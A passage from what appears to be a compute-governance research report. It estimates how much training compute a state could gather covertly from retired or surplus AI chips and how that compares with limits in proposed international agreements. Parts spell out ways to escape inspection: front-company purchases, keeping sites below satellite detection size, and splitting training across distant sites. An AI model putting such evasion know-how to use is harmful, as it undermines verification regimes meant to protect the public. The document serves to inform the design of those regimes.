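Forecasts based on a chip's age miss sales made for other reasons. In April 2025, some Chinese AI data centors had so few customers that they began selling their Nvidia RTX 4090Ds, the Chinese-market version of a gaming card. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese data centers refurbing and selling Nvidia RTX 4090D GPUs*, citing the trade publication DigiTimes Asia, reports that less than 20 percent of capacity was in use, while a center needs more than 70 to 75 percent to make a profit. Renting out the cards would have taken three to five years to recover their cost, while selling them immediately brought in 20,000 to 40,000 yuan each (about $2,700 to $5,500).

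The data centers dismantled and refurbished the cards, then sold them as new. Tom's Hardware could not tell whether anyone had used them before. After a sale like this, an inspector would be unable to match the apparently new card in a shop to the card on a data center's asset list, unless someone had recorded the serial number in both places.

New American limits on foreign data centers that rent advanced chips to Chinese companies caused the next surplus. The Commerce Department announced the limits on 16 November 2026. Kasanmascheff reports in *Nvidia B300 Chip Exporters Have to Find New Buyers* that sellers soon began offering thousands of Nvidia B300s, a recent Blackwell chip. The president of GPU Mart, a marketplace for AI hardware, said one seller had given the rule as its reason. A thousand B300s would equal about 2,500 H100e by Epoch AI's ratio for Blackwell, nearly as much as Core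 4's entire offer.

Many of the B300s may never have run in a data center, which would make them surplus rather than retired, but they reached the market through some of the same channels as used hardware. The effect on rents was modest, with the hourly price of a B300 falling from $7.72 in late October to $7.19. Mint found no confirmed buyers. A state seeking hardware could take advantage of such a moment, when owners want to sell quickly and a large order attracts less attention than usual.

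### American export rules

American export rules treat a used accelerator like a new one. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) classifies chips by their rated performance, then decides by destination and customer whether an exporter needs a license. Its main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on:

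A100: 312 × 16 = 4,992 TPP

H100: 989 × 16 = 15,824 TPP.

The A100's rating has not changed since 2020, so it remains a controlled chip. The V100's rating is about 2,000, which is below the limits that BIS set in October 2023, so exporters can ship V100s to most countries without a license.

A controlled chip remains subject to export rules when it is resold abroad. Before the November 2026 rule, exporters needed licenses to ship to about 40 countries, and to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries wherever those companies operated, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The requirement also covered reexports from one foreign country to another and transfers to a new user within a foreign country. The November 2026 rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. In those five countries, companies headquartered in the United States can receive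 chips without a license but must report every month, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that shipments to the United Arab Emirates now need licenses too, except in deals among preapproved companies.

The rule also requires a license to supply a data center anywhere that will give companies from China or other restricted countries access to more than 12 million TPP, or about 758 H100s or 2,404 A100s. The 9,600 A100s on eBay would come to about four times that limit, while 400 A100s come to 2 million TPP. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that chips already installed abroad can need authorization if their owner later rents them to such customers. BIS expects suppliers to keep records of how a foreign data center checks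 its customers. These records could help identify who uses a chip, but they belong to the supplier, and BIS sees them only if it asks.

Sales within the United States are much less visible. An American dealer can sell used A100s to another American company without an export license, and the export rules do not require either company to report the sale. A seller would break the law by knowingly supplying a buyer who plans to export the chips illegally, but a front company could deceive the seller. The first export record would then appear only when the chips reached the border, and only if the exporter declared them honestly.

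The rules also leave owners free to retire hardware. In May 2026, BIS issued guidance confirming that its license requirement covers Chinese companies' operations outside China. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), the guidance did not require lawful data centers to stop the "use, storage, disposal, or servicing" of controlled chips. They would still need any license required for the chips' next owner.

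Some governments and companies are starting to collect more information. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Cloud companies in Southeast Asia must now use Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tracking to become official Nvidia partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. A company that buys used A100s from a dealer can avoid that requirement by not becoming a partner.

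### Smuggled chips and repair shops in China

Controlled chips have reached China in large numbers despite these rules. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought in about 660,000 H100e through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median is about two thirds of what owners worldwide would release by 2030 in the middle case for retired chips.

Epoch AI does not separate used chips from new ones. Two alleged schemes, one involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the other Megaspeed, account for about 252,000 of the 282,000 H100e in its main table of cases. Large shares of both were B200s, which were too new to have been retired. The cases Epoch AI identifies as A100s cover only 466 chips, 400 of them in one case. Several other cases have no chip model listed, so the true number of A100s is probably higher. The cases show that smugglers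 can move far more hardware than a small covert program would need, but they reveal little about how much of it was secondhand.

Sellers inside China may not know where their stock came from. A Washington Post reporter visited Shenzhen's Huaqiangbei electronics market, where a dealer quoted about $3 million for a server with eight B300s. The dealer said he got his cards from Hong Kong and did not know their earlier history, according to Tom's Hardware's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*. An inspector who questioned such a dealer would learn only where he had bought the cards.

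More evidence survives at the buyer's end. Thubron's *China's military obtained Nvidia chips despite US export controls, report claims* reports that the intelligence firm Wirescreen examined about 3,800 public Chinese procurement records and found around 500 cases between 2019 and 2025 in which military units sought Nvidia products. Some records name both buyer and seller. One shows that Northwestern Polytechnical University bought two H200s from Shaanxi Bosuan Network Technology, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia H200 chips reach Chinese universities through local suppliers and rented servers*. These buyers used open procurement even though American rules restricted the chips. A program that a government was hiding from its treaty partners would be unlikely to buy so openly.

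Chips that break in China can also stay in use because independent shops repair them. Nvidia cannot legally service restricted chips there, but buying, selling and repairing them is legal under Chinese law. BNN Bloomberg reports that about a dozen small companies offered repairs in July 2025, mostly for H100s and A100s. One could repair up to 500 chips a month and another up to 200. They replaced fans and broken parts and fixed circuit boards and memory. The larger shop charged $1,400 to $2,800 per chip, at most 14 percent of the lowest black-market price for an A100.

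Industry sources told Reuters that an Nvidia chip generally runs for two to five years before it needs repair. A repaired chip could last much longer. The two shops could together repair 8,400 chips a year, so at that failure rate they could keep roughly 17,000 to 42,000 chips running.

Inspectors would have good reason to visit repair shops, since customers bring in chips that may not appear in any import record. But the shops themselves can also hold a lot of computing capacity. The larger one advertised a test room with space for 256 servers. Filled with eight-chip A100 servers, that room would hold 2,048 accelerators, or about 645 H100e, 40 times the capacity limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues. An inspector would have to determine whether the machines in such a room were there for testing or were training a model.

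## What it takes to train a model on used hardware

The repair shop's test room could hold 2,048 accelerators, but those chips could train a large model together only if fast links connected them. A training cluster also needs compatible servers, working software, power, cooling and spare parts. How hard these are to provide depends on the chips' age and whether they come in complete servers.

### What each generation can do

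The 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-center chips doubled every 1.43 years, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026). At that pace, a six-year-old chip has about one eighteenth the speed of a new one.

The table compares the server versions of the V100, A100 and H100. The chip, memory and link speeds come from *DumpsterCluster*, in which Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe the working cluster they built from used V100s. The other figures are Nvidia's published specifications.

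| | V100 | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit speed | 125 TFLOP/s | 312 TFLOP/s | 989 TFLOP/s |
| Number formats for fast training | FP16 | FP16, bfloat16, TF32 | FP16, bfloat16, TF32, FP8 |
| Memory | 16 or 32 GB | 40 or 80 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory speed | 900 GB/s | 1,555 GB/s (40 GB version) | 3,350 GB/s |
| Links to other chips in the server | 300 GB/s | 600 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
| Rated power per chip | 300 W | 400 W | 700 W |
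| Nvidia software | Older CUDA versions only | Current | Current |

Memory limits the size of the model that a group of chips can train. A common method needs about 16 bytes per parameter to store the parameter, a more precise copy of it, the latest correction to it (the gradient) and running averages that help set the next correction. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs about 1,120 gigabytes, which would fill 70 16-gigabyte V100s, 28 40-gigabyte A100s or 14 80-gigabyte H100s and leave no room for intermediate results. A group of 400 40-gigabyte A100s would have enough memory for a much larger model. Together they have 16,000 gigabytes, and DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, would need about 10,700.

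V100s are also harder to program. Their fast 16-bit format, FP16, covers a narrow range of numbers, so very small gradients round to zero unless the program scales them up first. The A100 and H100 support bfloat16, which covers a much wider range and is standard in recent training code. A team with V100s would have to adapt that code to old versions of CUDA. Some popular code does not run on V100s, including FlashAttention-2, which speeds up a central step in language models.

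Mixing generations wastes some of the faster chips' capacity. In ordinary training, every chip must finish its share of a step before the next step begins. If an A100 gets the same share as a V100, the A100 spends about 60 percent of its time waiting. Engineers can give the slower chips less work, but they have to work out how to divide it for each mixture of chips.

### Loose chips and complete racks

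In the simplest form of large-scale training, each server holds a copy of the model and processes different examples. The servers then average their gradients over the network before any of them can begin the next step.

Suppose fifty servers, each with eight A100s, train a model with 10 billion parameters. Each step covers four million tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, so

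FLOP per step = 6 × 10 billion × 4 million = 2.4 × 10¹⁷.

At 50 percent utilization, the 400 chips finish this work in about 3.8 seconds. The gradients fill 20 gigabytes, and each server sends about twice that amount under a standard averaging method. A server can send 40 gigabytes in 0.2 seconds with eight 200-gigabit-per-second network cards, but needs 32 seconds with a single 10-gigabit-per-second card. If the chips sit idle during the transfer, utilization falls to about 48 percent with the fast cards and about 5 percent with the slow one.

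A buyer of complete racks, such as Core 4's, gets the fast network along with the chips. Loose accelerators come either as expansion cards, which fit many servers, or as bare modules, which fit only a matching board. Someone who buys 400 bare modules must also find 50 of those boards, plus servers, network cards, switches and cables.

Cao and colleagues showed that a small team can train a model on used hardware. They combined 128 V100s with used processors, memory, boards and network cards. Each eight-chip server had four 100-gigabit network cards. The cluster cost about $32,000 in 2024 and would have cost $22,000 in March 2026, when V100s sold in bulk for about $60 each. Its peak speed is about 16.2 H100 equivalents, slightly above the capacity limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

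The team used the cluster for inference, where peak speed was a poor guide to performance. With an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama model, the 128 V100s processed 7.6 times as many tokens per second as one H100, or a little under half as many per H100e. With a 70-billion-parameter version, they processed only a thirteenth as many as eight H100s, despite having twice the peak speed. The V100s ran different software from the newer chips, so the hardware may not explain the whole gap.

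Eight A100s did much better, processing 43 percent as many tokens as eight H100s on the larger model, although their peak speed is only 31.5 percent as high. Training makes different demands on a chip, but these results suggest that H100e is a far better guide to an A100's performance than to a V100's.

### Interruptions and permanent losses

Most faults interrupt a training run without destroying a chip. Ordinary training needs every chip to work at the same time, so one fault can stop the whole run. Operators therefore regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the model and its training state, and restart from the latest one after a fault.

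Early runs on A100s stopped often. Meta's engineers restarted the OPT-175B training run on 992 A100s more than 105 times, or about once every 14 hours, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites a review that found dealing with failures took 56 percent of the training time. Meta's later Llama 3 405B run used up to 16,384 H100s and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, according to *From Detection to Recovery* (2026). That is about one every three hours, but the rate per chip was less than a third of OPT's.

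The interruption rate has since fallen further. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a run at Meta on about 32,000 GPUs that had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. Hardware faults caused 78 percent of them, most often in GPU memory. Recovery took only 3 to 5 percent of the running time.

With eight chips in each server, a run on 400 chips would stop about every 35 hours at OPT's rate, every five days at Llama 3's and every nine days at the most recent rate. Even if each stop took an hour, the run would lose only about 3 percent of its time at OPT's rate, which a small covert cluster could tolerate. Interruptions are a serious problem for a large company using 100,000 GPUs, where Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes.

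Operators can often resume training on the same hardware after a failure. *Leto* (2026) reports that this worked for 22.7 percent of failures in 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, and for 73 percent in a study of 256 GPUs. Other faults need a reset or a repair. *ReviveMoE* notes that IBM's AI clusters had hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month, and that many of those faults needed repair by the vendor. A covert program could not easily ask Nvidia for help, so it would need its own technicians or a discreet repair shop.

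Permanent losses of accelerators are much rarer. The best recent figures come from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, counted 14,821 serious errors on its 448 A100s in 895 days. The operators replaced four of those chips, all of which had failed to start. They also replaced two of 608 H100s in 146 days, because of memory faults. Converted to annual rates, these losses are:

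A100: 4 ÷ (448 × 895 ÷ 365) = 0.4 percent a year

H100: 2 ÷ (608 × 146 ÷ 365) = 0.8 percent a year.

Six replacements are too few to establish which chip lasts longer. The H100s had uncorrectable memory errors 3.2 times as often per chip, which Cui and colleagues attribute mainly to their larger memory. Yet an H100 server averaged 292 hours between errors of any kind, compared with 154 for an A100 server. Both systems were fairly new, and the chips were busy only about half the time, so an old chip in a continuous training run may do worse.

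The used V100s in Cao and colleagues' cluster lasted about as well. The team recorded 58 incidents in a year and fixed 50 of them with resets. The other eight required new parts: five CPUs, two network cards and one V100. One loss among 128 accelerators is a rate of 0.8 percent a year. But the team had tested the chips under load and rejected weak ones before building the cluster, so a buyer who skips that step should expect more losses. The CPUs failed more often, with five lost out of about 32.

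### How many chips survive

Records from an older machine, the Titan supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, suggest higher losses. Titan ran 18,688 GPUs for nearly seven years. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* analyzes more than 100,000 GPU-years of operation and finds that reliability depended on how well the machine removed heat.

Later writers draw very different failure rates from that study. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses an average life of 2.8 years, which it converts to a failure rate of 0.3 a year. At that rate, 17 percent of the chips would survive six years. But Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, points to the study's survival curves for the best-cooled section of each cabinet. More than 95 percent of the GPUs there survived three years. After six years, survival ranged from over 60 percent in the highest positions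 to over 90 percent in the lowest.

The failure counts also make 0.3 look far too high. In the version of the data that *SSH-Net* (2026) uses, 4,220 of 19,319 GPUs, or 22 percent, had one of the two main kinds of failure during the whole period. Over about 100,000 GPU-years, that is roughly 4 percent a year. This estimate is rough, but it is a more sensible cautious assumption for old chips than 30 percent.

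If the failure rate stays constant, the number of survivors follows a simple formula, in which e is about 2.718:

surviving chips = starting chips × e^(−annual failure rate × years).

The next table applies it to a program that wants 400 A100s for three years.

| Annual failure rate | Basis | Survivors from 400 chips | Chips needed at the start to have 400 left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | Delta's A100s | 395 | 405 |
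| 0.8% | Used V100s after testing | 391 | 410 |
| 4% | Rough rate from Titan | 355 | 451 |
| 30% | *GATE* | 163 | 984 |

At 4 percent a year, the program would need 51 extra chips to cover permanent losses. It would also need spares to fill in for chips awaiting a reset or repair. Cui and colleagues estimated from simulations that about 5 percent extra capacity would keep a job available 99.9 percent of the time. That adds 20 chips, for a total of 471, or 59 eight-chip servers.

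A constant failure rate is a simplification, because chips may fail more often as they wear out. Even so, the rate would have to be many times higher than recent measurements for failures to significantly limit a three-year program. An inspector should not assume that a missing batch of A100s has stopped working just because it is old.

### Power for the same computing capacity

Newer chips' power advantage holds for whole servers as well. Nvidia sells its own eight-chip servers under the name DGX, with a maximum power of 3.5 kilowatts for the V100 version, 6.5 for the A100 and 10.2 for the H100. Dividing by each server's computing capacity gives:

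V100: 3.5 ÷ (8 × 0.126) = 3.5 kilowatts per H100e

A100: 6.5 ÷ (8 × 0.315) = 2.6 kilowatts per H100e

H100: 10.2 ÷ 8 = 1.3 kilowatts per H100e.

An A100 system therefore needs about twice as much power as an H100 system for the same peak speed. A cluster of 400 A100s (126 H100e) would draw up to 325 kilowatts. H100s with the same peak speed would draw about 161 kilowatts, and V100s about 440. Cooling equipment would add to all three figures.

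The difference can be much larger when old chips fall short of their peak speed. For the 70-billion-parameter model at Chinese electricity prices, Cao and colleagues estimate that power for the V100 cluster costs about thirty times as much per token as power for eight H100s. A state could afford the electricity, but it would also have to supply that power and remove the heat without attracting attention.

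### Finding a hidden site

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites can reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones. It equates 10 megawatts with about 10,000 H100e. At the DGX power ratings, 10 megawatts would run about 12,300 A100s, which equal only 3,900 H100e, about half of what H100s would provide on the same power. The 9,600 A100s that Core 4 offered would draw about 7.8 megawatts before cooling, close to the size that satellites can reliably detect.

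Cooling equipment is the main visual clue. A 10-megawatt site needs large cooling towers or chillers, which look out of place beside a building of about 2,000 square meters. A 1-megawatt site can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A 100-kilowatt site fits in a 12-meter container, and its cooling units look like those on many commercial buildings. A cluster of 400 A100s falls between the 100-kilowatt and 1-megawatt sizes.

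Electricity records can help locate training sites if the local utility cooperates. Data centers draw power steadily, while most commercial buildings use less at night. But cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills also have steady loads, and a 100-kilowatt load would be hard to pick out among millions of commercial customers. A site with its own generators might not appear in utility records at all.

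A state that actively hides its data centers could conceal even more compute. Koopmanschap and Barten think hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e cannot be ruled out, although they consider the upper end difficult. Retired hardware makes it more difficult, because 100,000 H100e of A100s would need about 260 megawatts.

The 10-megawatt figure rests on a single public analysis, which tested a computer program that identifies data centers in satellite images. The program found every site in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. The largest of those four drew only 3.2 megawatts, so the test cannot show where detection starts to fail between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Intelligence agencies may also be able to find smaller sites than a public program can.

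### Training across several sites

A state could divide its chips among several sites, each too small to stand out. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with about 5,000 chips each could together do a large training run. Companies already train across neighboring buildings, but they use very fast private networks. In Meta's system, each building holds complete copies of the model, so the buildings exchange only gradients. Salpekar and colleagues report that messages between buildings take 30 times as long as messages within a rack.

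Distant sites with slower connections need a different method. Each site starts with the same copy of the model and trains it separately for hundreds of steps. The sites then exchange their changes, average them and continue from the result. Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced a well-known version, DiLoCo, in 2023.

The method greatly reduces the time chips spend idle. Suppose two sites with 400 A100s each train the 10-billion-parameter model from the earlier example over a 1-gigabit connection. Sending 20 gigabytes of changes takes 160 seconds. If the sites did this after every 3.8-second step, their chips would be idle about 98 percent of the time, compared with about 8 percent if they did it once every 500 steps.

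This calculation leaves out a drop in training quality. The copies of the model diverge between exchanges, so the averaged model may learn less than it would from the same amount of ordinary training. More sites and longer gaps between exchanges tend to make the drop larger.

One of the better-documented runs is INTELLECT-1, which Prime Intellect completed in 2024 with H100s on three continents. The model had 10 billion parameters and trained on a trillion tokens, which takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP, or 2 percent of DeepSeek-V3's training compute. Prime Intellect reported that the chips were computing 83 percent of the time, and 96 percent when they were all in the United States.

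The largest decentralized run to succeed by mid-2026 reached only about 0.1 percent of the scale of the leading companies' models, according to Astral Codex Ten, which does not name the run. A run of that size could still matter to an agreement. If a leading model takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 0.1 percent of that is 5 × 10²³. This is above the 10²² FLOP at which the draft by Scher and colleagues would start monitoring training, but below the 10²⁴ at which it would ban it. Public projects are also weak evidence of what a government could do, because a government could use better connections and put far more chips at each site.

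### Work that needs fewer connections

Inference requires much less communication than training. Scher and Thiergart propose using this difference to control declared chips. An agreement could let a group of 128 chips communicate freely with one another but restrict the group's outside connection, so that it could send text to users but not exchange gradients efficiently with other groups.

The same difference makes poorly connected old chips more useful for inference. Cao and colleagues spread the 70-billion-parameter model over as many as 80 V100s, with each chip passing its result to the next. This needed about 3 gigabytes per second between chips, around 1 percent of the speed of the V100's links. A smaller model can fit in a single server, which then needs no fast connection to other servers.

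A covert program could also use inference to generate training data. One model writes conversations, computer programs or solutions to problems, and developers select the best examples to train another model. Servers in different places can generate the examples separately, because they only need to send back text. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the 128 V100s processed 21,500 tokens per second on a set of typical chatbot conversations. At that rate, they would process about 56 billion tokens in thirty days, or a few hundred gigabytes of text. An inspector who found such a cluster without a fast network could rule out efficient large-scale training there, but would still need to check whether it was producing data for a training site elsewhere.

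## How much training compute the used supply could provide

A stock of used chips can be large enough to break an agreement's limits and still be far too small to compete with a leading AI company. To find out which is true of a given stock, an analyst has to convert chips into training compute. The basic formula needs one more factor for old hardware, because a cluster spends some of its time stopped:

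training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × share of time running × length of the run in seconds.

The number of chips includes only those working on the run at any one time, not spares. The peak speed has to be the one for the number format used in training. An A100's peak is 312 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic.

The examples below assume a fast network and 35 percent utilization while the chips are running, slightly below the 38 to 43 percent that Meta reported for its Llama 3 405B run and well below the 50 percent that Scher and colleagues assume. The share of time the chips are running is a separate factor that allows for faults and restarts. Meta lost 3 to 5 percent of its time to recovery on a modern cluster, so 95 percent is a reasonable guess for a competent team, though optimistic for one without spare parts.

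A covert program might stretch the length of its training run more than any other factor. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. A company in a race can't extend its runs forever, because chips and algorithms improve while it trains, and a rival that starts later may finish with a better model. An agreement that froze progress in chips and algorithms would remove much of that pressure. All five factors multiply, so 100 chips running for four years do as much arithmetic as 400 chips running for one.

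### What 9,600 A100s could train

The 9,600 A100s that Core 4 offered on eBay make a convenient test case. Before any downtime:

peak speed = 9,600 × 312 × 10¹² = 3.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s

sustained speed = 3.0 × 10¹⁸ × 0.35 = 1.05 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s

compute in 90 days = 1.05 × 10¹⁸ × 7,776,000 seconds = about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

If stops took 5 percent of the time, the total would fall to 7.7 × 10²⁴.

These chips would pass 10²⁴ FLOP, the level above which Scher and colleagues propose banning training, in about 11 days. They could match DeepSeek-V3's training compute in 33 days. Scher and colleagues use an estimate of about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for training OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B, which these chips could supply in 55 days.

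The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The 9,600 A100s would need about 15 years to match it. Developers seldom publish their training compute, so there may be larger runs that outsiders cannot estimate.

The lot, about 3,000 H100e in all, would draw about 8 megawatts before cooling.

These figures cover only the run that produces the finished model. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of that on the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. A covert program that had to find its own methods might therefore need several times the compute of its final run. A program that copied a published method would need much less, and Epoch AI makes the same point about companies that follow the leader.

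### Limits in four proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten collected the limits in four proposals for international agreements: the draft by Scher and colleagues; *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), a design for a "Compute Pause Button"; *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues; and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*.

| Limit | Scher and colleagues | Al Ramiah and colleagues | Miotti and colleagues | Aguirre |
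|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training that needs monitoring or a license | 10²² FLOP | None | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Ban on training | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Ban on further training of an existing model | 10²³ FLOP | None | None | None |
| Capacity that needs monitoring or a license | 16 H100e | None | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |
| Ban on capacity | None | None | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10²⁰ FLOP/s |

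Koopmanschap and Barten list Al Ramiah and colleagues' 10²⁵ FLOP threshold as an outright ban, but the original text mentions it only as an example of a first ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny.

The next table shows how long old chips would take to reach these levels at 35 percent utilization, before downtime.

| Training compute | 9,600 A100s | 400 A100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 2.6 hours | 2.6 days |
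| 10²³ FLOP | 26 hours | 26 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 11 days | 9 months |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 110 days | 7 years |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) | 15 years | 363 years |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 30 years | 726 years |

The proposed thresholds for banning training differ by a factor of 1,000, so whether a dealer's stock of used chips is a threat depends on the proposal. The 9,600 A100s could exceed the strictest threshold in less than two weeks. Under the plans by Miotti and Aguirre, the same chips could run for decades without reaching the ban threshold, but after 110 days they would pass 10²⁵ FLOP, above which training requires a license.

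The capacity limits are easier to compare as numbers of chips. Sixteen H100e is about 51 A100s (16 × 989 ÷ 312). The licensing limits in the other two plans correspond to about 320 and 3,200 A100s, and their bans to about 32,000 and 320,000. Core 4's lot would need a license under either plan but would not break either ban.

The limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues also covers any cluster with more memory than 16 H100s (1,280 gigabytes), which makes it stricter for many old chips. Thirty-two 40-gigabyte A100s have exactly that much memory, so a buyer with four eight-chip servers would be at the limit, and adding a fifth would exceed it.

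Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 16 H100e partly because 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP at 50 percent utilization. That calculation assumes 8-bit training, which the A100 doesn't support. At the same utilization, 51 A100s would need about four years and 32 would need more than six. The limit therefore leaves a wider safety margin for older chips like the A100 than for H100s.

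A covert program could get around this margin by starting from someone else's trained model. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and developers have released the weights of many of them. Recalling those copies isn't feasible, so the draft sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of existing models. The 400 A100s in the table would reach that limit in less than a month, but would need nine months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP from scratch. Further training is therefore much more practical for a small program.

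### Taking a share of the retired pool

In the middle case, owners worldwide release working chips with a capacity of 963,000 H100e between 2026 and 2030. The next table shows what a state could do with 1, 5 or 20 percent of that supply, assuming 35 percent utilization and chips that run 95 percent of the time. In one scenario, the state already has all its chips when the agreement takes effect. In the other, it acquires the same number at an even rate over the following five years.

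| Share | Capacity | In hand: first year | In hand: five years | Gathered later: first year | Gathered later: five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,630 H100e | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁶ |
| 5% | 48,150 H100e | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁷ |
| 20% | 192,600 H100e | 2.0 × 10²⁷ | 1.0 × 10²⁸ | 2.0 × 10²⁶ | 5.0 × 10²⁷ |

A state that gathers its chips evenly over five years does only a tenth as much computing in the first year as a state that starts with all of them, because a fifth of the chips arrive that year and are there for half of it on average. Over the full five years, it does half as much. The table does not include permanent failures, which at 4 percent a year would lower the five-year totals for a state that starts with all its chips by about 10 percent.

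A state that already had just 1 percent of the pool could use enough compute within four days to exceed the training limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues. With 5 percent, it could match Grok 4's training compute in a year and reach 10²⁷ FLOP in two years. With 20 percent, it could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in six months.

Gathering chips later is also riskier than buying them today, when no inspectors are monitoring them. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, parties have 120 days to register every cluster above 16 H100e. After that, most retiring chips would come from declared sites, and a state would have to divert them past inspectors.

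The larger shares would be hard to hide because of the power they draw. The middle case, a mixture of mostly H100s and A100s, draws about 1.6 kilowatts per H100e before cooling. One percent of the pool would draw about 16 megawatts, 5 percent about 78 and 20 percent about 313. To keep every site below the 10 megawatts at which satellites can reliably detect data centers, the state would need at least two, eight and 32 sites, respectively. The distance between sites would slow their connections and reduce training quality.

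A state could more realistically hide a single 10-megawatt site and still use it for ordinary training. The site could hold about 12,300 A100s, which would perform 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, or 7,800 H100s, which would perform twice as much. Either set of chips would exceed a ban's threshold of 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP within months but would take at least a decade to reach 10²⁷.

Some inputs affect these results far more than others. The next table shows how much the results change when each input varies over a plausible range. These ranges are partly a matter of judgment, especially the range for the share that a state could take.

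| Input | Range | Largest result ÷ smallest |
|---|---|---|
| Date by which the state has gathered its chips | End of 2027 to end of 2030 | 28 |
| Share of the pool | 1% to 20% | 20 |
| Length of the run | 90 days to five years | 20 |
| Size of the five-year pool | Low case to high case | 18 |
| Chips in hand or gathered later | First year only | 10 |
| Utilization | 20% to 50% | 2.5 |
| Share of time running | 80% to 97% | 1.2 |

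The estimate depends most on the date. By the end of 2027, owners release only about 34,000 H100e in the middle case, and 5 percent of that is 1,700 H100e. By the end of 2030, 5 percent of the total released is 48,150 H100e. If an agreement took effect in 2028, most of the H100s would still be in the data centers where they started, and inspectors could count them there. Much of the debate about whether old clusters are usable concerns their technical condition, which could change the estimate by a factor of two or three.

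A state could divert more than a small percentage of the chips from its own data centers. In the middle case, A800s and H800s equivalent to about 118,000 H100s will leave service in China by 2030. One tenth of those chips could perform about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, slightly more than 1 percent of the world pool.

### New chips and chips already missing

New chips would be a better source for anyone who could get them. One percent of the TPU capacity Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 is 20,000 H100e, about twice as much as 1 percent of the retired pool over five years. By Epoch AI's count, that capacity would take 8,000 TPUs, whereas matching it would take more than 63,000 A100s. The gap is widening because the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

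Because so few companies make AI chips, Koopmanschap and Barten expect that inspectors could track each new chip from the factory to a declared site. As a last resort, governments could stop production. If this works, a covert program would have to rely on chips that left the factory before the agreement.

The chips smuggled into China in one year may have had as much capacity as 5 percent of the five-year pool. Epoch AI cites a very uncertain estimate by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist that more than 100,000 A100s and H100s arrived in 2024. That would be 32,000 to 100,000 H100e, depending on the mix of the two.

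A large stock of AI chips may also already be in private hands, with owners nobody can identify. Koopmanschap and Barten start from 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch AI could link 15.7 million to a specific company. They suppose that researchers could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Their figures appear to be in H100e rather than individual chips, because Epoch AI puts Google's five million H100e at about a quarter of the world total. A million H100e is about as much as the whole middle-case supply of retired chips through 2030, and inspectors who looked only at future retirements would miss it.

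### Are old chips too weak to matter?

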